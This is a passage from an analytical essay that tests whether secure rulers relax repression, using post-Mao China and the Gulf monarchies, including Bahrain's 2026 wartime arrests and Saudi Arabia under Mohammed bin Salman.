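The party called these reversals "corrections" rather than rehabilitations, and refused to correct 97 verdicts. It needed a few genuine rightists to maintain that the campaign had been justified. Deng Xiaoping, the veteran leader who had helped to run the campaign, said in December 1978 that it had been correct but had gone too far. Radio Free Asia's *Chinese Dissidents Call For Reparation for Persecuted 'Anti-Rightist' Intellectuals* reports that the official account still calls it "entirely correct and necessary". By the government's own count, more than 99.9 per cent of the verdicts were wrong. Some people who had been treated as rightists for 22 years were not eligible for correction because nobody had formally labelled them.

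Compensation mostly went to people the party needed. More than 500,000 cleared cadres received 1.01 billion yuan in back wages, about 2,000 yuan each. Former capitalists got back their frozen bank deposits, 2.64 million books and the value of about 3 million taels of gold (a tael is a little over an ounce). When party members complained, the department responsible explained that the economy needed the capitalists' technical and managerial skills. When peasants convicted of counter-revolution returned home, local officials turned down their claims for compensation and asked them to understand that the country was in difficulty. Zhejiang province rejected such claims again in 2010.

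### What a class label did to a family

The largest group had committed no offence. In the early 1950s the new government gave every family a class label, based on what the male head of the household had lived on in the three years before 1949 and which side he had taken. Children inherited their father's label. A boy born after his family had lost everything could grow up poor and still be classed as a landlord, while the son of a landlord who had joined the Communists in time counted as revolutionary. The Soviet Union had abandoned a similar system by the mid-1930s.

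*Chinese Society under Mao* (Wemheuer, 2019) describes how the "four elements" (landlords, rich peasants, counter-revolutionaries and criminals) were treated. Village officials often gave them the worst jobs, such as cleaning latrines, and attacked them again in each new campaign. Their class status also kept them out of the party, the army, public service and higher education. In villages near Beijing, about ten poorer households had to keep watch on each of them. They could not vote or speak freely, and once a month they attended an evening meeting where officials praised or criticised their behaviour.

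Their children suffered as well, though less uniformly. Treiman and Walder (2018), in *The Impact of Class Labels on Life Chances in China*, analysed a 1996 national survey of 6,090 adults. Six per cent of those from "bad" families had joined the party, compared with 20 per cent of those from revolutionary families. People from bad families were also much less likely to get into academic high schools. However, they were more likely than the children of workers and poor peasants to start primary school, probably because their parents valued education, and those who finished high school were no less likely to go on to university. They also found it harder to marry. One landlord's son in Pinggu County was still single at 32 because no family would accept him, and he married soon after his father lost the label.

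On 11 January 1979 the party leadership issued its *Resolution of the CCP CC concerning the removal of class-status labels*, which lifted the labels from landlords and rich peasants who had behaved well and gave their children ordinary status. Villagers met to judge each case. In one village they hesitated over two people who had stopped doing collective work, then agreed that the two had stopped because they were old. According to official figures, the number of people still designated as landlords or rich peasants fell from more than 4 million in late 1978 to about 50,000 a year later. Those figures exclude their children and grandchildren. The party had classed about 8 per cent of the rural population as landlords and rich peasants before 1949, so the relatives who shared the stigma must have numbered in the tens of millions.

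| Group | Size | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cadres investigated in the Cultural Revolution | 2.3 million reviewed and cleared by 1982 | Many returned to work, and over 500,000 received back pay |
| Rural cadres accused in the early 1960s | Over 2 million | Over 630,000 penalties revised by 1983, usually without compensation |
| "Rightists" of 1957 | About 550,000 | Verdicts "corrected" for all but 97 |
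| Landlords and rich peasants | Over 4 million in 1978, not counting relatives | Labels lifted from all but about 50,000 |

The effects of class labels faded slowly. Officials left them in the household registers, and middle schools kept asking for them until 1987. Treiman and Walder found that a bad label reduced a person's chance of joining the party about as much after 1979 as before, though it no longer kept children out of junior high school. Li, using a 2002 rural survey, also found that the schooling of men from landlord and rich-peasant families fell under Mao and then recovered.

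Ideology explains the delay in removing the class labels better than fear does. In his report of June 1979, Hua said that landlords, rich peasants and capitalists had ceased to exist as classes, though he added that the party must stay vigilant against the few enemies who remained. This fits the instrumental view, which holds that a regime has less reason to persecute a group that is no longer an enemy. But the landlords had lost their land by the end of 1952 and had posed no danger for a quarter of a century. If security were enough, the labels should have gone in the 1950s. Mao kept them because he believed that class struggle would continue for decades, and Wemheuer finds nothing in the available archives to suggest that he was pretending.

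### Contracts with households

Under Mao, most villagers farmed in production teams of about fifteen to forty households. They earned work points, which the team exchanged for a share of the harvest, and they could not move away without permission. Household contracts later replaced this system. The team still owned the land but assigned plots to families according to family size. Each family sold a fixed quota to the state at a set price and could eat or sell the rest.

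Under Mao, it had been dangerous to let peasants farm as families. After the famine of 1959–1961, which killed between 17 and 30 million people by most estimates, Deng Xiaoping and the head of state, Liu Shaoqi, had been willing to allow it, but Mao regarded it as capitalism. During the Cultural Revolution, Liu died of persecution and Deng was sent to work in a factory. When farmers at Xiaogang, a very poor village in Anhui province, secretly divided their fields around the end of 1978, they promised to bring up the children of any village leader who went to prison for it. Within four years, the government was telling other villages to divide their fields too.

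Scholars disagree about who drove the change. Lin, in *The household responsibility system in China's rural reform*, argues that peasants worked the system out without the central government's knowledge and that it spread on its merits. The leadership fully accepted it only in late 1981. Country Studies gives more credit to provincial administrators, who were trying out new arrangements in poor districts. Unger, in *Abandoning Collective Farming and the Effects on Labour*, finds that in the later stages the decision usually came from above. In 1983 he interviewed 28 people in Hong Kong who had just visited their home villages, in eleven provinces. In 24 of the villages, officials far above had made the decision alone. Only two villages had acted on their own initiative, and people in one of those expected the order to arrive soon anyway.

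The speed of the change also suggests that it was ordered from above. About 14 per cent of teams had switched to household farming by the end of 1980, 45 per cent a year later, and 97.8 per cent by the end of 1983. According to the socialist magazine Monthly Review, the share in Zhejiang, where provincial leaders were reluctant, rose from under 40 per cent in June 1982 to over 90 per cent the following April, after a series of meetings to correct the cadres' "leftist errors". Meng (2025) offers the most convincing synthesis in *Demystifying the complexity of institutional change*. Wan Li, the party secretary in Anhui, made it safe for peasants to experiment. He and Hu Yaobang later pressed the other provinces to follow, and replaced provincial secretaries who refused. So the idea was local, but most villages adopted it because their superiors told them to. Unger thinks that even the superiors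 were often guessing at the new line. After years of purges, provincial officials watched one another for signs of it and hurried to follow.

China ended collective farming mainly to repair the economy. By 1978 farm output had barely kept up with population for a generation, and the cities depended on imported grain. Output then grew by 7.7 per cent a year until 1984. Lin (1992), in *Rural Reforms and Agricultural Growth in China*, attributes about half of that growth to the end of collective farming, and finds that higher state prices for crops also helped. The leaders talked about harvests and incomes, and seldom about freedom. About three quarters of households in the villages Unger studied favoured the change, though almost none had been consulted. Widows, the elderly and families with many small children worried about losing the production team's protection.

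The return to family farming reduced repression in two ways. Peasants and officials no longer risked prison or disgrace for supporting it, which Mao had punished as political opposition. Villagers also gained some freedom from the cadres who had set their work and held their grain. They could now leave to look for jobs, though the government still refused to let most migrants settle in the cities with their families. This does not show that the party relaxed because it felt safer from the peasants, who had not overthrown it even during the famine, when it treated them much worse.

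### The Democracy Wall

In November 1978 people in Beijing began pasting posters on a brick wall at Xidan, west of Tiananmen Square. Some writers attacked Mao, and others asked for legal protection or the right to choose their leaders. Deng told foreign visitors that month that the posters were normal. In December Wei Jingsheng, an electrician at the Beijing zoo, wrote that China could not modernise without democracy. On 25 March 1979 he warned readers that Deng was becoming a new dictator. The police arrested him on 29 March, and the next day Deng announced the "four cardinal principles", which nobody was to question: socialism, the leading role of the party, dictatorship in the name of the workers, and the doctrines of Marx, Lenin and Mao. In October a court sentenced Wei to fifteen years in prison. By the end of the year the authorities had closed the wall, and in 1980 the legislature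 amended the constitution to remove the right to put up posters.

In the usual telling, Deng tolerated the posters while he needed them. Hua had supposedly tried to keep him out of office and to preserve Mao's policies with the "two whatevers", a February 1977 slogan about upholding whatever Mao had decided. The posters embarrassed Hua's side. In December 1978 the Central Committee adopted Deng's programme at a meeting known as the Third Plenum, and three months later he no longer needed critics. If this is right, it counts against the instrumental view, because Deng allowed free speech while his power was in dispute and suppressed it once he was winning.

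In *CCP Ideology, 1976-1980*, Teiwes and Sun (2023) reject most of that story. Internal records show that the leadership had formally agreed on Deng's return by 6 January 1977, a month before the slogan appeared, and the phrase vanished from the press within eleven days. Hua was already moving away from the Cultural Revolution, and he praised Mao to keep the party together. He and Deng differed in emphasis, but neither wanted an ideological fight to distract from the economy. The quarrels were mostly among lower-ranking theorists. Deng did push Hua aside in what Teiwes and Sun call a "quiet coup", but only by the start of 1980. Hu Yaobang, who was on the reformers' side, later told his secretary that there had never been a "whateverist" faction.

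On this account, Deng needed the posters much less as a weapon, and the crackdown looks more like a reaction to alarm. Many party members thought that the Third Plenum had gone too far and was causing disorder, and Deng responded to them in his speech of March 1979. Even Country Studies, which gives the older account, notes that Deng was criticized in 1979 over events including the democracy movement and a border war with Vietnam. He was stronger than he had been in the autumn, but he may have felt that the party was less secure.

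The revision therefore removes a neat counterexample to the claim that security brings relaxation, but it does not support the claim. Other leaders saw the same posters and were less worried. In June 1979 Hu Yaobang told the legislature that many comrades had criticised him for supporting the democracy movement and that he still kept his own opinion. More importantly, Deng did not relent when his position improved. By mid-1981 Hua had lost the posts of premier and party chairman, and Deng had no serious rival. Citizens had permanently lost the right to put up posters, Wei was still in prison, and that April the police had arrested the editors of several unofficial magazines.

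Deng had watched Mao use young people's posters and rallies to destroy the party leadership in 1966, and may have come to see any independent movement as a danger. If so, he still felt threatened in 1981, and his actions would fit the instrumental view. It would also mean that even after outlasting every rival, he felt too insecure to tolerate a few magazine editors.

Although Democracy Wall was gone, repression of speech had relaxed, judging by the penalties for similar acts. In 1977 a court had Li Jiulian shot for attacking the country's leader. Wei Jingsheng attacked the most powerful man in the party by name and was also convicted of passing military information to a foreigner, but he was not executed.

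### Births and crime

The government gave peasants more control over their work in these years but restricted how many children they could have. From 1979 it promoted a limit of one child per couple, with some later exceptions, and in the worst periods local officials imposed it by force. In 1983 a national campaign required an intrauterine device for women with one child, sterilisation for one partner in couples with two or more, and abortion for pregnancies without permission. Official health statistics for that year record about 20.7 million sterilisations and 14.4 million abortions. Very many of these were forced, though not all. Household farming probably made enforcement harsher, because families now wanted sons to work their land and cadres could no longer punish them simply by docking their grain.

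The campaign to reduce births was not repression in the strict sense, since the women it targeted had not opposed anyone. Deng's government wanted faster growth in income per head and believed that fewer births would bring it. A ruler with an ambitious plan can injure millions of people who pose no threat to him, and greater security makes the plan easier to carry out. The campaign is therefore evidence against a broader claim into which the instrumental view is often stretched, that a secure ruler would have little reason to treat people cruelly.

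The "Strike Hard" campaign against crime began in August 1983. Crime had been rising, partly because millions of young people whom Mao had sent to the countryside had come home without jobs. Deng told the police minister to make mass arrests. In September the legislature extended the death penalty to more offences and cut the time for some appeals from ten days to three. By the time the campaign ended in early 1987, courts had sentenced more than 1.7 million people. A widely quoted figure, never confirmed by the government, is 24,000 death sentences in the first year. Some people were imprisoned or even executed for sexual affairs and dance parties under the vague charge of "hooliganism".

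Most of those sentenced were ordinary offenders, so this campaign too was mostly not political repression, though it used Mao's method of quotas and public sentencing rallies. The authorities also still punished people for their political pasts. Before 1983 they investigated 480,000 people for their part in the Cultural Revolution and punished 210,000, imprisoning about 20,000 of them. By 1987 they had punished another 90,000 in a purge aimed at those who had risen through rebellion, factional fighting or violence. Some had tortured or killed people and deserved punishment, but the party was also trying to remove a generation of rebels whom the returning officials distrusted.

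In the 1980s, officials, intellectuals and landlords' children had much less to fear from the state than before, but because of these campaigns, a woman expecting a second child or a youth in a street gang might have had more.

### Why the party changed course

Mao's death determined when almost all of these changes happened. He had personally condemned many of the leaders whom Hua cleared, and he had stopped household farming in 1962. The Gang of Four would probably have continued the Cultural Revolution after he died, so their arrest in October 1976 mattered nearly as much as his death.

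Mao's victims in the party benefited first from the relaxation because they were returning to power. Deng had lost his posts twice, and thousands of other senior officials had spent years in prison or in the countryside. Much like Stalin's successors, they wanted their names cleared and did not want special investigators to come for them again. The 8964 Museum points out that each official who returned was also a likely supporter of Deng. But their return can't explain how the process began, because they needed someone in power to let them back. The first of them returned under Hua, who had been promoted during the Cultural Revolution. Teiwes and Sun find broad support among the party elite for reversing the verdicts, which suggests that many leaders who had kept their jobs were tired of purges too.

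Economic failure best explains the farm reform and the special treatment of former capitalists, but it explains their timing less well. The famine was a far greater failure than anything in the 1970s, yet it led to only a brief retreat before Mao returned to class struggle. Poverty led to lasting reform only when China's leaders were willing to blame the system for it.

The party also needed a new reason for people to accept its rule. The historian Daniel Leese, whose work Chen summarises, argues that the leaders built their legitimacy on a promise that the Cultural Revolution would never return, and that they confronted the past mainly to stay in power. The limits they set on this reckoning support his argument. Deng said in 1978 that the party would never do to Mao what Khrushchev had done to Stalin. The prosecutors of the Gang of Four left out thirteen matters that they could not separate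 from Mao or Zhou Enlai, including the persecution of Liu Shaoqi. In 1981 the party formally held Mao chiefly responsible for the Cultural Revolution but kept his thought as its official doctrine.

The leadership's sense of security played a smaller role. Hua's confidence in November 1978 probably made it easier to clear so many people at once, and a leadership that feared collapse might have waited. But the party had been at least as safe from its subjects in the mid-1960s, when it began the Cultural Revolution. Fear left over from Mao's campaigns may also have helped, since few people outside Beijing dared to test how far the new tolerance went.

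### The killings of 1989 and after

Hu Yaobang became party leader in 1981 and lost the post in January 1987, after Deng and other elders blamed him for being soft on student protests. When he died in April 1989, students went to Tiananmen Square to mourn him and to ask for a freer press and action against corruption. In 1978 the party had praised an earlier crowd for mourning Zhou Enlai there. This time Deng approved an editorial that called the protests "turmoil", a word party documents used for the Cultural Revolution. By mid-May about a million people were on the streets of Beijing, and people were protesting in hundreds of other cities. On the night of 3 June the army fought its way to the square, shooting at people who blocked the roads. The government admitted to 200 to 300 deaths, including soldiers, and other estimates range from several hundred to several thousand.

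Repression therefore returned when a serious threat appeared, as the instrumental view predicts, but not all the leaders wanted to use it. Zhao Ziyang, the party's general secretary, favoured talking to the students, and spent the rest of his life under house arrest for refusing to support martial law. Yang Shangkun and Bo Yibo, whom Hua had cleared in 1978, supported Deng, and Yang, by then the head of state, helped to organise the troops. Their suffering under Mao had made both men determined to protect officials from purges, but they were still willing to have protesters shot.

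In recent years the party has also withdrawn some of the freedom to discuss its past. In 2013 Xi Jinping, its leader since 2012, ruled that nobody should use the reform era to discredit the Mao era, or the reverse. The official verdict on the Cultural Revolution is still negative, but Chen found that state media ignored its sixtieth anniversary in 2026 and that censors quickly deleted independent comment. The government has also resumed punishing whole communities. From 2017, when Xi had no visible rival, it detained perhaps a million Uyghurs and other Muslims in the western region of Xinjiang, using digital surveillance to help choose them.

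## The Gulf monarchies

Six monarchies make up the Gulf Cooperation Council: Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman. Most of their ruling families held power before oil made them rich. The Al Said have ruled in Oman since the 1740s, and the Al Khalifa took Bahrain in 1783. No election can remove any of these rulers, yet for long periods most of them killed few of their subjects for political reasons. They also gave citizens free schools and hospitals, cheap housing and often a government job.

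Supporters of the instrumental view can therefore cite the Gulf as a case of autocrats who felt safe and behaved mildly. The smaller monarchies had no earlier terror on the scale of Franco's or Stalin's, so they had less repression to relax. An account of these monarchies needs to explain why repression was usually low and why it rose when it did.

All six Gulf monarchies became rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue rather than on taxing their people's work (such states are the model for governments made rich by AI in the "intelligence curse" argument). Political scientists disagree about how this income affects a ruler's behaviour. According to rentier state theory, developed in the 1980s largely from Middle Eastern examples, he co-opts the whole population by spending it on welfare, and they leave politics to him. Formal models of oil dictatorships predict that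 he keeps the money, because he does not need productive workers to tax and educated citizens might organise against him.

Some oil states have done far more than others for their people's welfare. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog 2023) compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Between 1995 and 2014 each earned slightly more than $8,000 per head from natural resources, and one man had ruled each country since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea it fell from 263 to 109, which was still worse than the average for sub-Saharan Africa. (The paper labels the Equatorial Guinea figures infant mortality. If that is right, the gap is even wider, because infant mortality leaves out children who die after their first birthday.) Teodoro Obiang, Equatorial Guinea's president, has been secure enough to stay in office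 since 1979, but most of his people remain in abject poverty.

### Oman before and after 1970

When companies found oil in Oman in the mid-1960s, Sultan Said bin Taimur ruled one of the poorest countries in the region, and he refused to share the new money. He was obsessed with avoiding debt, and he distrusted schools, telling British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people." In his 1968 budget, 75 per cent of spending went to defence, 1.3 per cent to health and 0.8 per cent to education.

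The defence money was spent on fighting a revolt that had begun in 1965 in Dhofar, the southern region. In 1968 its leaders became openly Marxist and announced they would liberate the whole country and the neighbouring sheikhdoms. Hunger and oppression mattered more than Marxism to the ordinary fighters, who could see living standards rising elsewhere in the Gulf. In 1969 a second group began to organise discontented young Omanis across the country. By December the British consul general doubted that Said could last beyond 1971. In July 1970, after the second group had attacked the armed forces in the north, Said's son Qaboos deposed him with British backing.

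Within days Qaboos ordered schools, clinics and water supplies. Government spending had more than doubled by 1971 and grew by another 70 per cent in 1972. The number of schoolchildren rose from 750 in June 1970 to 10,000 by the end of the year, and the number of schools from 3 to 68 by 1973. He also kept fighting the rebels, with military help from the Shah of Iran, and in 1975 he still spent 45 per cent of a much larger budget on defence and security. He treated rebels who changed sides generously, and the revolt was over by 1976.

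Eibl and Hertog have good evidence of what Qaboos was thinking, because British officials wrote confidential reports on their talks with him. In April 1971 one official recorded that the sultan "fully realized the importance to the stability of the Sultanate" of rapid development. Qaboos may have been telling the British what they wanted to hear. But they had complained bitterly about his father's reluctance to build schools, and would probably have complained about Qaboos too if he had been reluctant.

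Said had faced the same rebels for five years and would not build the schools, so the threat alone did not produce them. The change took a new ruler, as it did in the Soviet Union and China, and the British had a large part in choosing him. Oil income was also growing fast, especially after 1973. Eibl and Hertog point out that Said had oil money too and kept it, though he had far less than his son.

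Later events in Oman fit the instrumental view better. In 1994 the government arrested several hundred people over an alleged Islamist plot, and courts sentenced some of them to death. Qaboos commuted the death sentences and pardoned the prisoners the following year. In 2005 he pardoned 31 men within weeks of their conviction for plotting against the state. By then he had ruled for 35 years and had no serious challenger, so he could release plotters at little risk. But he had become secure by winning a war and then spending heavily on the population.

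### The comparison across countries

To find out whether Oman was unusual, Eibl and Hertog compared oil-rich and oil-poor countries worldwide from 1950 onwards. They counted a country as oil-rich if it had consistently earned at least $500 per person from oil. They counted a country as threatened from the first year in which experts rated its anti-system movements as highly active and a substantial threat to the regime. Such a movement had to have a mass following and want fundamental change, so palace plots and passing riots did not count. They also separated movements that wanted to take over the central government from those that wanted to secede.

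Nobody can observe what Oman would have looked like without a revolt, so the researchers estimated it. Their main method, generalised synthetic control, assumes that a country's result in a given year, such as the share of teenagers in secondary school, is a sum of several parts:

Y = δT + x′β + λ′f + ε

T is 0 before a threat begins and 1 afterwards, so δ is the effect of the threat. The term x′β covers measured characteristics such as income and war, f represents trends that many countries share, λ is how strongly a particular country follows them, and ε is whatever remains unexplained. Eibl and Hertog estimated the shared trends from countries that never faced such a threat. They then used each threatened country's record before the threat to estimate how closely it followed those trends, and projected its path forward. The estimated effect is the difference between that projection and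 what happened.

The table gives the results for secondary enrolment, which they consider the strongest test because secondary schools are expensive. The figures are average changes, in percentage points, over the 15 years after a threat began.

| Aim of the movement | Oil-rich countries | Oil-poor countries |
|---|---|---|
| Take over the central government | +15.0 (9 countries) | −0.5 (13 countries) |
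| Break away from the state | +0.4 (4 countries) | −5.5 (6 countries) |

Access to basic education and health care also became more equal in oil-rich countries where a movement had sought central power. The proposed explanation is that rulers cannot easily buy off separatists with such services, and that poor governments must choose between soldiers and teachers, while oil-rich governments can pay for both.

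As a check, they also used difference-in-differences, which compares how threatened and unthreatened countries changed over the same years. This version measures oil income on a continuous scale. Its coefficients imply that a country with Oman's oil income would gain about 8 points in secondary enrolment, roughly half the main estimate. The central results hold without the Middle East, so they do not depend on Gulf rulers copying one another.

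The 15-point gain is based on only nine countries. Threats also do not arise at random, because neglect may cause revolts, as it seems to have done in Oman. The effect appeared only when the movement was left-wing, perhaps because leftists want redistribution and Islamists often have other demands. The Gulf adds little to the comparison because every Arabian oil state eventually faced such a movement, so there is no example of how a Gulf ruler would have behaved without one. Still, the timing is hard to explain if rulers become generous because they feel safe.

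A secondary result was that physical repression increased after threats of every type, in oil-rich and oil-poor countries alike. Threatened rulers in oil-rich countries increased both welfare spending and repression, so a country's good schools are no evidence that its police have become less violent.

### 2011: grants, jobs and arrests

During the Arab uprisings of 2011, Gulf rulers again offered their citizens money and jobs. After protesters brought down the presidents of Tunisia and Egypt, King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia announced spending of about $130 billion on housing, jobs and salaries. Kuwait had already promised every citizen 1,000 dinars (about $3,600) and more than a year of free basic food. Qatar, where hardly anyone had protested, raised civil servants' pay by 60 per cent. When demonstrators blocked roads in the Omani port of Sohar, Sultan Qaboos dismissed a dozen ministers and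 promised 50,000 jobs, though police also shot dead at least one protester.

The same governments punished people for small acts. The UAE gave its citizens a large share of its oil wealth and had almost no protests, but in 2013 it convicted 69 people of plotting to overthrow the government. Many of them belonged to an Islamist association that had petitioned for an elected parliament. A Qatari court sentenced the poet Mohammed al-Ajami to life in prison in 2012 over verses that criticised Arab rulers. An appeal court reduced the term to 15 years, and the emir pardoned him in 2016. These dynasties were safe by any ordinary measure. Either they did not feel safe after watching Hosni Mubarak fall in eighteen days, or they saw no reason to tolerate critics they could jail with few consequences.

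### Bahrain since the 1990s

Bahrain is a more direct test of the instrumental view, because repression there has risen and fallen several times under one family, the Al Khalifa. They are Sunni, while most of their subjects are Shia, and they have less oil to share out than their neighbours. Responsible Statecraft's *Bahrain runs into the buzzsaw of US war, reacts predictably* (2026) describes the country as deeply indebted and dependent on richer states for its survival.

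Between 1994 and 1999 Bahrainis demonstrated and rioted for the return of the parliament the emir had dissolved in 1975. About forty people died. The police held thousands, many of them under a decree that allowed three years' detention without trial. By the time the emir died in March 1999, the unrest had largely subsided. His son Hamad freed the remaining political prisoners, let exiles come home and abolished the decree. In February 2001 more than 98 per cent of voters approved his charter for a constitutional monarchy. A year later he declared himself king and issued a constitution that gave an appointed chamber as much legislative power as the elected one. He also protected officials from prosecution for torture.

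Bahrain relaxed repression in 2001 after unrest had declined, as we would expect if the instrumental view is right. But Hamad had also recently succeeded his father and needed to establish his own rule. He granted what the protesters had been asking for, so he was probably trying to win over an opposition that his father had suppressed without meeting its demands.

On 14 February 2011 protesters returned to the streets, and thousands camped at the Pearl Roundabout in Manama, Bahrain's capital. A month later Saudi Arabia sent about a thousand soldiers across the causeway and the UAE sent police. The king declared a state of emergency, and within two days his forces had cleared the roundabout. An inquiry he appointed found that 35 people had died in the two months from mid-February, five of them from torture, and nearly 3,000 had been arrested. Employers dismissed thousands of workers for taking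 part. The government later banned the main opposition party and, in 2016, stripped the country's leading Shia cleric, Isa Qassim, of his citizenship.

Foreign protection worked in Bahrain in 2011 much as it had in Hungary after 1956. Saudi troops made it very unlikely that the protesters would win, and the government became harsher after the troops arrived. It did not need to bargain with most of its population because it could rely on a neighbour's army.

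In 2024 Bahrain's king pardoned hundreds of people jailed for political activity. *Iran war spurs crackdown on clerics in tiny Gulf state Bahrain* (Azhari, 2026) reports that Bahrain also began talks that year with Iran, with which it had broken relations in 2016. Bahrain's rulers regard Iran as the main outside power behind Shia opposition, so they believed that both a foreign and a domestic danger had receded. Thirteen years of repression had also left the opposition without a legal party.

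This relaxation lasted less than two years. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and Iran fired drones and missiles at the Gulf states that hosted American forces. Bahrain came under attack because it hosts the US Navy's Fifth Fleet, whose presence was one of the dynasty's protections against attack. According to Azhari, the accuracy of the strikes alarmed the government. One hit a hotel shortly after American personnel had moved there, and officials suspected that someone inside the country was helping Iran aim. Some Bahrainis praised the attacks online. After American strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, who was also a spiritual guide to many Shia, mourners protested in the streets.

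By 19 March the authorities had arrested 168 people for online posts or peaceful demonstrations, according to the Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *The Gulf region and neighbouring countries* (2026). By 5 May local activists had counted more than 303 arrests, many more than the government had announced. In early March the police rearrested Mohammed al-Mousawi, who had been released in 2024 after more than a decade in prison. He died in custody around 27 March, and UN News' *Middle East war* (2026) reports serious allegations that his jailers had tortured him. Prosecutors sought the death penalty in some spying cases.

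In May and June Bahraini police arrested more than 50 Shia clerics and preachers. On 16 November a court in Manama convicted 69 defendants of running a terrorist group with Iran's Revolutionary Guards, sentencing 64 to life and five to 15 years. Sixty were clerics, according to campaigners cited in *Scores of Bahraini Shi’ite clerics get life in jail* (Choukeir and Azhari, 2026). Isa Qassim, who is in his late eighties and lives in Iran, was sentenced to life in his absence. Rights groups had complained of torture, coerced confessions and secret proceedings in a joint statement, *Bahrain* (Amnesty International, 2026). Prosecutors replied that the defendants had lawyers and could question witnesses. Other Gulf states backed the court, according to *Bahrain jails Shia clerics over alleged Iran plot amid torture claims* (Euronews, 2026). That week Iranian drones were again attacking American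 installations in Bahrain after a two-month lull.

The head of public security, Tariq Al Hassan, told Azhari that the state was confronting an ideology that "demands obedience to Iran's leadership above Bahrain's sovereign authority". He was justifying mass arrests, so his words are weak evidence that the government was afraid. But Western diplomats and Gulf officials also described the government as worried, and missiles were hitting the country. The government had further cause for worry in April, when a hardline editor in Tehran declared that Bahrain was Iranian territory, a claim Iran's government does not officially make.

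Bahrain is therefore the best support in the Gulf for the instrumental view. Repression rose with unrest in the 1990s, 2011 and 2026, and fell in 2001 and 2024, when the danger seemed to have passed. But the security forces kept the means to resume it, and people the king had pardoned were at risk as soon as he felt threatened again. The Al Khalifa resemble Ferrero's frightened ruler more than Machiavelli's calculating one, and their repression may have helped to cause the next threat. The clerics tried in 2026 belonged to a community whose main party the government had banned and whose members had spent years in prison or exile. Iran had an audience there partly because the community was excluded from Bahraini politics.

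### Arrests in the other monarchies during the war

In the rest of the Gulf, almost all the reported arrests were over speech. Amnesty International's *Gulf States*, published on 1 June 2026, found that authorities across the region had arrested more than 1,000 people for posting videos of the attacks, spreading supposed rumours or sympathising with Iran.

| Country | Arrests and trials over wartime expression | Dates |
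|---|---|---|
| UAE | At least 375 arrests | 3 March to 8 April |
| Qatar | 313 arrests | 28 February to 9 March |
| Bahrain | More than 303 arrests, by activists' count, including protesters | To 5 May |
| Kuwait | 33 announced arrests, and verdicts on 204 defendants | March to 7 May |
| Saudi Arabia | None announced, but at least 3 foreigners detained | March onwards |
| Oman | None announced | March onwards |

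The UN human rights office gave the same figure for Qatar but only 109 for the UAE. The Abu Dhabi police announced the arrest of 109 people on 20 March, so the UN probably counted a single police operation. Kuwait's courts were more lenient than its ministers. The courts acquitted some of the 204 defendants, suspended punishment for most and sent 25 to prison, 23 of them for three years.

Governments at war often forbid people to film where missiles land, because the pictures help the enemy correct its aim. Some of these arrests would therefore have been lawful in a democracy, but many others had nothing to do with targeting. In Kuwait, State Security detained two women aged 73 and 67 over their social media posts, and the police held three people for a video that mocked the situation in the country. A new Kuwaiti law sets a penalty of up to ten years in prison for false rumours that weaken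 confidence in the armed forces. Amnesty thinks the Gulf governments wanted to protect their image as safe havens, which seems right for the UAE and Qatar, whose economies depend on foreigners and their money. If so, they were protecting their revenues more than their hold on power.

Bataineh argues in *The Arab Monarchies' Crackdown on Speech Is a Sign of Political Fear* that the arrests show the rulers were afraid of their own people, who were angry about the war, Gaza and their governments' ties to Washington. She may be right about Bahrain, where crowds chanted "Down with the king". Her argument about the other states is close to circular, because her main evidence of fear is the crackdown itself. Qatar's government arrested 313 people in ten days without facing any visible opposition movement. A ruler with an efficient police force may order such arrests because they are easy to carry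 out, rather than out of fear.

### Saudi Arabia under Mohammed bin Salman

Saudi Arabia never fitted the picture of a mild monarchy well. In January 2016 it executed 47 people in one day, including the Shia cleric Nimr al-Nimr, a leading critic of the royal family. After King Salman made his son Mohammed crown prince in June 2017, life became freer for most Saudis but more dangerous for critics, which makes the country's record since then harder to classify.

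Saudi women gained the right to drive in June 2018 and could travel without a male guardian's permission from 2019. Cinemas reopened after more than three decades, men and women went to concerts together, and the religious police, who had lost the power of arrest in 2016, largely disappeared from the streets. Most of the old rules had enforced religious morality rather than repressed opposition. The crown prince removed them to bring women into the workforce, attract tourists and win the support of the young, a form of co-optation that added social freedom to the usual jobs and subsidies.

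Mohammed bin Salman punished opposition more harshly. In September 2017 the police arrested dozens of clerics and intellectuals. In November they confined hundreds of princes, officials and businessmen in a Riyadh hotel until most of them had handed over money or property. In May 2018, weeks before the ban on women driving ended, they arrested several of the women who had campaigned against it. Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in the Saudi consulate in Istanbul that October.

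Penalties for the same act also rose. In 2013 a court sentenced Mohammad al-Qahtani, a co-founder of an independent human rights association, to ten years in prison. In 2022 an appeal court gave Salma al-Shehab, a doctoral student with a small following, 34 years for tweets supporting jailed activists. Courts later cut her sentence, and she left prison in 2025. In 2023 a court sentenced Mohammed al-Ghamdi, a retired teacher, to death for posts and videos that few people had seen, then replaced the sentence with 30 years in prison.

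The instrumental view can explain the arrests of 2017. The crown prince had just displaced an older cousin and broken with the custom of sharing power among branches of the family, so he had dangerous rivals. The later court sentences are harder to reconcile with this view. By 2022 he had held that cousin in detention for two years and taken control of every branch of the security forces, and he had no visible challenger. If he repressed only in proportion to threats, he should have had no reason to punish a man with a handful of followers.

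The later sentences better fit Ferrero's usurper, who has only results to justify his rule and cannot tolerate doubts about them. The crown prince has staked his position on transforming the economy, and Saudi courts have jailed economists and clerics who questioned his plans or merely failed to praise them. Judges and prosecutors may also be competing to seem loyal. When an American interviewer asked about al-Ghamdi's death sentence in 2023, the crown prince said he was ashamed of it and blamed bad laws that he had not yet changed. He had already changed many other laws by decree, which makes this excuse hard to accept.

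### Citizenship and visas as weapons

Counts of prisoners and executions leave out much of the coercion in the Gulf, because governments there can also punish people by expelling them or revoking their citizenship. Generous welfare wins these governments acceptance, but it also strengthens this threat. A Kuwaiti who loses citizenship may also lose a government job, a subsidised house, free medical care and the right to stay in the country.

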